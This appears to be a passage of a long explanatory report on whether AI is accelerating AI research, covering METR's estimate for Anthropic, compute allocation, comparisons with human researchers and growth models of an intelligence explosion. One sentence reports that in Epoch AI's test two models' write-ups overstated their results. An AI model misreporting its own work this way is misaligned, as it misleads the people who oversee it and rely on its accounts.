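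Anthropic has also let parallel agents run a whole research project on how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model does worse when it learns from the weak model's answers than from correct ones, and the goal was to close as much of that gap as possible. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents, which shared their findings, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours at a cost of $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

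Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic because there was so much more code to check. The company now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Employees also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

### METR's estimate that progress doubled

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the effect on Anthropic's progress as a whole. It had access to the company's internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

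METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index, on which scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

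The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores might have understated Anthropic's progress, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that the released models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying pace.

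METR believes that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely did research entirely on its own.

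In informal polls, employees gave much higher estimates. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

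AI progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. These models brought a one-time jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period includes the first reasoning models, but METR still thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

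### Missing evidence and growing compute

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Even with the full evidence, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

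The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, separately objects that METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. AI agents use inference compute to write software, design experiments, create training data and analyse results, and every leading developer has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Other critics cited in the newsletter observed that Anthropic's spending on compute appears to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

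Steady growth in training compute can't explain a faster pace, because it would have contributed just as much to progress in the baseline period. The point about inference is harder to answer. It is compatible with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, since inference compute runs the agents, but it leaves open whether research sped up because the agents became more capable or because Anthropic ran many more of them. Keeping up the pace would require ever more chips if the main reason was the number of agents, but some of the acceleration could continue on Anthropic's existing chips if the main reason was better models.

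Anthropic's safety policy depends on a similar distinction. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already, while the company said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an earlier warning threshold, although it agreed with Anthropic that they posed little catastrophic risk. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

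Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can grade, and that developers use reinforcement learning to train models on the same kind of task. Higher scores therefore don't show that the models have improved as much at the parts of research that are harder to grade. METR shares this concern, but adds that its estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

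### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested one of those abilities in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method.

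Those two models could run many experiments, but that did not make up for lacking a good enough idea. Many more copies might have found one. OpenAI spent roughly a thousand times as much on Navier–Stokes, and the human method was not one person's first attempt either, since researchers mostly publish the ideas that work. In the supervision project, Anthropic's agents had an easier human result to beat, which two people had produced in about a week.

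In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Salvaggio describes agents that persisted with approaches that had clearly failed and did not use feedback well. More copies with the same habits would probably waste effort in the same way, unless a person or a better model told them when to start again.

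### How developers divide training compute

How developers use their compute also shows what they expect from training. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 nevertheless took less compute to train, and *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why. Until late 2024, pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took up nearly all the compute in a training run. OpenAI then found that reinforcement learning for reasoning improved a model far more per unit of compute. It could expand this stage many times over on a smaller model and still use less compute in total.

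A smaller model was also a practical choice, because the same compute allows more reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Doing as much on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more chips and more time to get the methods working. Epoch AI expected later models to use more training compute again once OpenAI could expand pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 shows that the training method can matter more than the amount of training compute. Because the method changed between the two models, the comparison can't show how much an extra unit of training compute adds to capability.

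Pretraining became a source of large gains again in 2026. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text and corresponds to the error L in the Chinchilla formula. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same almost three years later, so apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Scores began to improve with GPT-5.3, and the model that started producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76.

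Pachocki observed that important abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Better pretraining may have let the models solve problems that no number of copies of earlier models could, or it may only have made very rare successes common enough to notice. The measure is also imperfect because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement.

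OpenAI attributes the faster improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. This differs from METR's account of Anthropic, although the two companies measured different things.

Less is known about how developers divide compute among the models they are training. Some evidence comes from a week in August when OpenAI tightened security for work on its Astra model. The number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. This increase offset about 85% of the reduction, so OpenAI quickly found other uses for most of the chips. Given these figures, the other models must already have been using about three times as many chips as the Astra class, though Astra's share was probably unusually low because OpenAI had imposed other restrictions in July.

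### Whether inference costs last

When training teaches a model to reason for longer, part of the improvement comes from extra tokens, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at a fixed number of tokens and also teaches it to make good use of many more. He compared reasoning models with their predecessors and found that most of the gain came from the extra tokens.

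This changes how much a fixed number of chips can do. If a new model solves harder problems but needs 100 times as many tokens for each, the 139,000 copies in the earlier example would finish only as many tasks a day as 1,390 copies using the old number of tokens. Avoiding the extra tokens through more reinforcement learning would take a lot of compute at the exchange rate of 0.5 that Ord's figures imply.

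Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the extra cost of any particular ability does not last long, because developers reach the same performance with fewer tokens or train smaller models to do what only large ones could do before. Its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

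If prices fall 13-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in cost would disappear in about 22 months. But if each year's best models needed 100 times as many tokens as the previous year's, the cost of using the best model would still rise almost eightfold a year. Epoch AI's estimate applies to a fixed level of ability, while Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching each new level. A company that automates routine office work can wait for prices to fall, but a developer that wants its best model to help build the next one has to pay the higher price while the model is new.

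The pretraining gains in 2026 weaken Ord's argument somewhat, because a model that predicts text better can improve without writing more tokens. However, each token costs more if the model is also larger. The recurring cost also matters less for discoveries than for services. OpenAI does not have to pay for the Navier–Stokes proof again, and a developer whose agents find a better training method can use it in every later model.

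## Comparisons with human researchers and brains

Agents have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but nobody has yet observed a system far better at AI research than the best people. There is little direct evidence even about current systems. METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks for AI research have no human baseline, or only one for 8 or 40 hours of work, and that their problems are often unlike those in frontier research. Experiments that compare researchers' productivity with and without AI are very hard to run accurately. Forecasters therefore estimate what a better model would add by looking at differences between species and between people.

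### Larger brains and longer childhoods

In the interview with Patel, Shulman argued that human evolution resembles a developer's decision to train a larger model for longer. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, which corresponds to a larger model, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn, which corresponds to more training. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved the brains of many species, counted the cell nuclei to find the number of neurons, and found regular patterns in how brains change as they get bigger. She describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. If a larger brain and a longer childhood explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, then more training compute can produce new kinds of ability without a new kind of design.

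According to Shulman, other animals didn't evolve such large brains and long childhoods because the disadvantages usually outweigh the benefits. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months. Half of the young live to three months but only one in 1,024 lives to 30 months, so a childhood ten times as long leaves 1/512 as many adults. A developer that trains a model for ten times as long pays only about ten times as much. Brains also use energy that an animal could spend on fighting disease or surviving a famine. Humans benefited from larger brains and longer childhoods because they were large and long-lived, and because language and technology gave each child far more to learn.

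Even so, people get very little training for the size of their brains. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the brain's synapses as about 10¹⁴ parameters and count one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹. At the usual 20 data points per parameter, a brain would need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, which would take 63 million years to collect at that rate. The best ratio for a brain may be quite different, but early death limits how long people can train, and developers face no comparable limit when training a model.

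Shulman also gives population size a role. He cited work by the economist Michael Kremer suggesting that technology advanced faster in larger connected populations, such as Eurasia's. Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques, because a skill can disappear when the few people who know it die. These populations differed in size but had the same kind of brain, so the comparison supports running more copies. Other primates use sticks and stones as tools, but they don't actively teach one another, and their technology has stayed the same for hundreds of thousands of years. If their brains are the reason, a larger population would not have helped them much.

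We can't use this comparison to calculate how many more people would match a given increase in brain size, because brain size, childhood, language and the motivation to copy others all changed during human evolution, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Brains also learn differently from language models. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 30 years of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the training run in the earlier trillion-parameter example.

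Tom Davidson had used the chimpanzee comparison before, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He estimated that humans have three times as many synapses as chimpanzees and learn for one to two times as long, which amounts to three to six times the training compute. A developer who triples a model's size would normally triple its data too, which takes nine times the compute. The model might therefore improve by more than the step from chimpanzee to human. Davidson warned that this reasoning treats intelligence as a single quantity, when an AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

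Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, bases another estimate on differences in brain size among people. A 12% larger brain is associated with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Extending this relationship to a tenfold increase in training compute implies a gain of six standard deviations, or three if half of the increase goes into more data. Age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ, which would exaggerate the effect.

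The gains in AI itself have been much smaller. Greenblatt compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times less training compute after allowing for better methods. On exams that people also take, GPT-4 scored between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations higher, or around one standard deviation per tenfold increase in training compute. Greenblatt gives this comparison more weight than the brain data and estimates slightly more than one standard deviation per tenfold increase.

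### Counting a better model as extra copies

To measure every improvement in AI software on one scale, Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement speeds up AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. An improvement that halves the compute needed to run a model is one doubling by definition. When an improvement makes the model more capable, they have to estimate how many doublings in the number of copies would speed up research by the same amount.

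Forecasters use "effective compute" to mean physical training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date. If researchers double training efficiency, a model of given capability takes half as much compute to train. A developer can then use the same chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice as many, so the developer's effective compute has doubled.

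Let N be the number of times output per unit of inference compute doubles when effective training compute doubles. N is the same quantity as c in the formula output ∝ I × T^c. It already allows for the 1.41-fold higher running cost of a model with twice the training compute. But the developer in this example got the better model from a better algorithm, and the model is no larger than before. Each copy therefore takes 1.41 times less compute than N assumes. Since 1.41 is the square root of 2, this adds half a doubling, for a total of

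N + 0.5

doublings of copies. Davidson and Houlden report that toy machine-learning experiments put the total at about 1.7 and studies of human productivity at about 2.5. They use 2, giving more weight to the experiments. The corresponding values of N are 1.2, 2 and 1.5, all within the range of c that researchers have measured by trading training against inference.

The next step is to work out how much extra copies speed up research. Davidson and Houlden define p as the number of times the pace of software progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labor suddenly doubles. They calculate it as

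p = λ × α = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

The factor λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or waiting for one another. The factor α is the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than from compute for experiments. Faster thinking avoids the penalty in λ because it adds no one to coordinate. Progress is 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast if the original researchers each think 30 times faster instead.

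With p at 0.3, doubling the number of copies makes research 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as fast. Doubling effective training compute has the same effect as two doublings of copies, so it makes research 2^(0.3 × 2) = 1.52 times as fast. A tenfold increase in copies makes research 2 times as fast, and a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes it 4 times as fast.

These figures for training assume that the improvement comes from better algorithms. A developer who buys more training chips gets a larger model and can run fewer copies of it on the same inference hardware, so the developer gains N doublings instead of N + 0.5. If N is 1.5, doubling the training chips makes research 1.37 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it 2.8 times as fast. Training still adds more than running more copies, but by a smaller margin.

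Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for λ and let p range from 0.15 to 0.6. In an online comment, Davidson preferred a λ of 0.4, which would lower p to 0.2, and mentioned possible evidence for values as low as 0.2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that 30 times as many researchers would make progress three times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. This corresponds to a p of 0.32, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.53. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's estimate, but Kokotajlo and Lifland based theirs on a list of what the extra researchers could usefully do, not on measurements.

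In this calculation, the conversion rate alone determines which option comes out ahead, because p applies equally to copies and to improvements counted as copies. If p is 0.15, doubling copies makes research 1.11 times as fast and doubling effective training compute makes it 1.23 times as fast. If p is 0.6, the figures are 1.52 and 2.30.

### Whether numbers can replace ability

In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader questioned whether capability can be converted into an equivalent number of copies. The data come from adding researchers of roughly human ability, and almost none cover researchers with very different abilities. The reader argued that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could make in the same time.

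The reader imagined a person who could memorize and understand the whole internet. Such a person would approach research in a way nobody had tried, and might have little trouble with many ideas that everyone else had found nearly impossible. Past records of how quickly ideas become harder to find would then be of little use in predicting that person's first year. The reader acknowledged that historians disagree about how much science depends on a few geniuses, and that the answer probably varies by field. Geniuses may matter more in fields where progress depends on understanding something complicated than in fields where people can try many things and keep what works.

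Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better AI researchers rather than more of them, partly because developers would already have so many copies that further doublings would add less. But he argued that the conversion between number and quality only has to hold for small steps in quality. Even if no number of average researchers can match a genius, some number can match a researcher slightly better than average.

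Davidson's illustration supposed that raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation is worth having three times as many researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation gives the same speed-up, six of them make progress 1.5⁶ = 11.4 times as fast. In the model, this counts as 3⁶ = 729 times as many researchers. Davidson accepted that 729 times as many average people might not be able to make progress that fast. The number of copies is only a unit for expressing the gain in ability, and the forecast is right as long as the estimate for the first standard deviation is right and each later one has the same effect.

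The reply is sound as a way of forecasting the pace of research, but it implies that more copies can't substitute for greater ability. If greater ability is equivalent to 729 times as many researchers only as a modeling convention, a developer can't skip training the better model and run 729 times as many copies of the old one. The forecasting model also assumes that each tripling of copies helps equally, however many there already are. Davidson called this extremely unrealistic for literal copies, but appropriate when most of the "copies" stand for greater ability. He hoped that these two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out.

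Greenblatt's essay suggests that adding people could quickly become an impractical way to find greater ability. If a profession has 2 million people and their abilities follow a normal distribution, the best person from two Earths would be about five standard deviations above the median, the best from 500 Earths about six, and the best from 400,000 Earths about seven. Going from five to six therefore takes about 250 times as many people, and going from six to seven takes about 800 times as many, compared with the constant factor of three in Davidson's illustration. The two figures measure different things, since Greenblatt is searching for one outstanding person and Davidson is adding up the work of a group. But a problem that only an outstanding researcher can solve is closer to Greenblatt's case.

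According to Greenblatt, human variation probably ends at around seven to nine standard deviations because of the brain's physical limits, so no number of Earths would produce a person beyond that range. He believes the best Go program trainable with 10²⁵ operations would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths.

It is uncertain whether later steps in ability are worth as much as earlier ones. Davidson thought they might be worth more, because the world's best researcher has no competition for the ideas that only they can find. He suggested comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best to see whether the gains grow toward the top. Greenblatt observed that the best researchers at AI companies seem to be much better than the median, so the gains probably don't stop immediately above the human range, but he also thought it plausible that they shrink sharply not far beyond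 it.

Another LessWrong reader objected to combining so many software improvements into a single number. This reader wanted the model to at least separate efficiency from quality, and pointed out that an insight from today's systems may not hold for systems 10 or 100 times as large. The single number does hide the distinction that matters most to a developer choosing between copies and training, since a model that costs half as much to run and a model that solves harder problems can both count as one doubling.

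### A check against a survey

Davidson also tested his conversion against a survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They had asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers. The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choices about which experiments to run.

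If p is 0.3, the company of median researchers would need 450 times as many people to go 6.25 times as fast. This suggests that even within the human range, making up for lower ability takes a very large number of extra people.

To compare the survey with training, Davidson needed to know how much effective compute would turn a median researcher into the best one. Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up 20-fold in a ranking of human professionals, for example from 2,000th to 100th. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world. Going from 1,000th to first then takes log 1,000 ÷ log 20 = 2.3 tenfold increases. If these together make research 6.25 times as fast, each one makes it 6.25^(1/2.3) = 2.2 times as fast.

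Davidson's first result was 1.5, because he started from 2.5 instead of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use 2.5 for a company that starts with its actual mix of staff, some of whom are already better than the median. They assume this company gets half of the full gain on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of 6.25. Davidson corrected his result to 2.2 after another reader noticed the mismatch.

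Both results are well below the fourfold speed-up that Davidson's own conversion implies, and he said he might have given too much weight to capability. He added that, by this check, doubling effective training compute would help less than doubling the number of copies, which seemed wrong to him. In the table, that comparison holds for the first result but not for the corrected one. The number of copies stays the same in all the training rows, and p is 0.3 throughout.

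| Change and source of the estimate | Speed of research after a doubling | Speed after a tenfold increase | Doublings of copies that each doubling is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training, survey (first result) | 1.13 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| More copies | 1.23 | 2.0 | 1 |
| More training, survey (corrected) | 1.27 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| More training, toy experiments | 1.42 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| More training, value used by Davidson and Houlden | 1.52 | 4.0 | 2 |
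| More training, human productivity studies | 1.68 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

With the corrected figure, training leads by so little that the result depends on p. Changing p affects only the row for copies, because the survey estimates the effect of better researchers directly. Training leads if p is below 0.34. With the first result, p would have to be below 0.18.

Training does worse if the developer has to buy the extra compute. After a tenfold increase in training compute, the same inference chips can run only about a third as many copies of the larger model. This lowers the corrected figure from 2.2 to about 1.6, which is less than the 2.0 from running ten times as many copies of the old model.

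But the check also leaves out part of what training provides. In Greenblatt's estimate, the tenfold increase in effective compute improves ability, allows three times as many copies, and makes each copy 1.25 times as fast. At Davidson and Houlden's rates, the extra copies and speed make research another 3^0.3 × 1.25^0.5 = 1.55 times as fast, which raises the total from 2.2 to 3.4. Davidson acknowledged that this would narrow the gap with his figure of 4. If the developer buys the compute, the total is about 2.4. That is still more than copies provide, so the full comparison favors training, though by less than Davidson and Houlden's conversion does.

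All of these inputs are uncertain, since eight acquaintances were answering a hypothetical question and Greenblatt's ranking rule is a guess. The respondents also imagined a company of different people who were all as good as the best, whereas copies of one model share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this loss of variety would multiply the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95. At the low end, replacing a company's actual staff with the same number of copies of its best researcher would reduce the pace to 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.7 times what it was. Extra copies of an older model would also share blind spots, so the loss of variety is not a reason to prefer them to a better model.

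## Growth models of automated AI research

The comparisons with human researchers show what a single improvement in AI might do to the pace of research. If AIs do the research, a faster pace brings the next improvement sooner, and that improvement speeds up research again. Growth models describe this loop over many rounds. Most keep the number of chips fixed and are used to study whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. Software here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around the model.

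*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes two possible outcomes. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI speeds up its own progress even if outside inputs such as human labor and training compute don't grow. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Real capabilities can't become infinite, but in the simplest equations any lasting acceleration leads to this result, so forecasters have to add limits separately.

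### When a feedback loop speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates the loop with identical AIs that each write one research paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, the same chips can run twice as many AIs.

Suppose the first doubling requires 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. One AI needs 2 months for the first doubling, two AIs need 3 months for the second, and four AIs need 4.5 months for the third. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles. Now suppose the work grows by half each time, from 2 papers to 3 to 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each takes 75% as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are.

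The loop breaks even when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. The returns to software research, r, express this as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling takes m times as much work as the one before, then

r = log 2 ÷ log m

This gives 0.63 when the work triples, 1 when it doubles and 1.7 when it grows by half.

All the AIs in this example are equally capable, so research adds only copies. Forethought accounts for better AIs by converting gains in capability into extra copies, as Davidson and Houlden do.

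Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves 32-fold in about 300 days. If r is 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 days and so on, and the whole infinite series, including the first doubling, takes 81 days.

### The equations

Davidson and Houlden describe the loop with three equations. Leaving out two constants that only set the units, they are

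dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is its rate of improvement. R is the total research input, which combines the AIs' research labor, L, with the compute for experiments, C. As before, α is the share of progress that comes from thinking, and λ allows for duplicated work. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. The constants a and d fit the model to the initial pace of progress.

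The third equation closes the loop. Doubling S doubles the research labor, because that is how Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software. Since C is fixed, combining the equations shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to

S^(λα − β)

Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), because it adds labor, and divides it by 2^β, because further improvements are harder to find. Progress accelerates only if λα is larger than β. Since λα is the parallel-labor exponent p, and r is p/β, this condition is the same as r > 1.

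Each doubling of software takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and p affects how sharply. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, p is 0.3 and β is 0.25, which makes r 1.2. Each doubling then takes only 3.4% less time than the last. If r were 2.5, each would take 12% less time, and the pace of progress would double after five or six doublings.

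If a developer doubles the chips that run its AI researchers, L doubles at every level of software, so progress is 1.23 times as fast from then on. But r stays the same, so in this model no number of extra copies can turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. A single larger training run doesn't change r either. Capability affects the loop by changing how much research labor each software improvement adds.

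### The jump at the start

Davidson and Houlden start the loop when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They assume that 30 AIs replace each researcher, and that each AI is as capable as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. The extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, which together make progress about 15 times as fast.

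Estimates from surveys and other methods ranged from 5 to 28 for AIs of roughly this ability. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AIs would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

This jump comes entirely from having more and faster researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of making the researchers more capable. They estimated that AIs that match the best programmers but have weaker research judgment would speed up software progress 5-fold, while AIs as good as the best human researcher would speed it up 417-fold. The second figure assumes the same number and speed of AI researchers as Davidson and Houlden do. Both figures are guesses about systems that nobody has built, but the gap between them is much larger than the effect of the number of copies in Davidson and Houlden's calculation.

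### From 1.4 to 1.2

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. When the number of human researchers and the quality of software both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. The best data Davidson and Houlden found were Epoch AI's for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They adjusted this figure in five steps.

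| Reason for the step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure from image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AIs more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve models after the main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't explore new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

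The 0.75 is a judgment. Growing compute has let researchers run more small experiments each year, but not more experiments at the scale of the largest models, because those models keep getting bigger.

The factor of 9/16 reflects another advantage of growing hardware. Each new scale lets researchers discover algorithms that work only at that scale, including some that are easy to find. OpenAI avoided this effect by measuring progress at a fixed level of capability, and estimated that training efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data.

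For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can improve by about ten more orders of magnitude and that r falls by the same amount with each one, reaching zero at the limit. They expect three of these orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by 30%.

The increase in r from 1.4 to 2.8 accounts for gains in capability. It assumes that each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of the number of copies. If it were equivalent to only one, the other adjustments would lower r to 0.6, and progress would slow. For progress to accelerate, r must end above 1, which requires each doubling of training efficiency to equal at least 1.67 doublings of copies. The estimate of 1.7 from toy machine-learning experiments gives an r of 1.02, and the estimate of 2.5 from studies of human productivity gives 1.5. The forecast of acceleration therefore depends on a conversion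 that Davidson and Houlden call speculative.

They checked their result by counting only the compute needed to run a model. They read the Chinchilla results as implying that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts this compute by a factor of two to four, so they lowered their starting estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques such as distillation, pruning and storing results for reuse. They concluded that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if gains in capability are not counted.

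However, this check omits the main estimate's reductions for fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden do not make the calculation, but multiplying their range by the same two factors, 0.75 and 9/16, gives an r of about 0.4 to 0.8. Reducing that by another 30% for worsening returns gives 0.3 to 0.6. With these corrections, a loop that only reduced the compute needed to run each copy would slow down.

Estimates for other fields vary widely. Forethought lists Epoch AI estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, it gets 4 by dividing efficiency growth of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Its best guess for AI was about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware.

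Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. In their simulations, software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten years into one. Each year of progress includes the usual contribution from growing compute, so software improvements alone have to match what software and compute normally contribute together.

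The loop adds little speed in the central case. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. By then, the pace is only about 1.3 times what it was at the start. Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. The loop matters much more in simulations where r starts well above 1 and the limits are far away.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

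In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, rejects the single measure of software and divides research into tasks instead. The single measure implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

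Some tasks are within AI's reach, and only people can do the others. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, here written u. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. With a fixed number of chips, higher efficiency has the same effect as more AI researchers. Let X be the AI labor available, measured in human researchers, and H the number of people. Total research output is

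R = [u^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − u)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. When σ is zero, extra work can't compensate at all, and output depends entirely on the slowest task. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's *GATE* model. The formula applies when there is enough AI labor for people to work only on the tasks AI can't do. Otherwise people help with the other tasks too, and output is H + X.

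The table applies the formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers. Output is in units of one human researcher.

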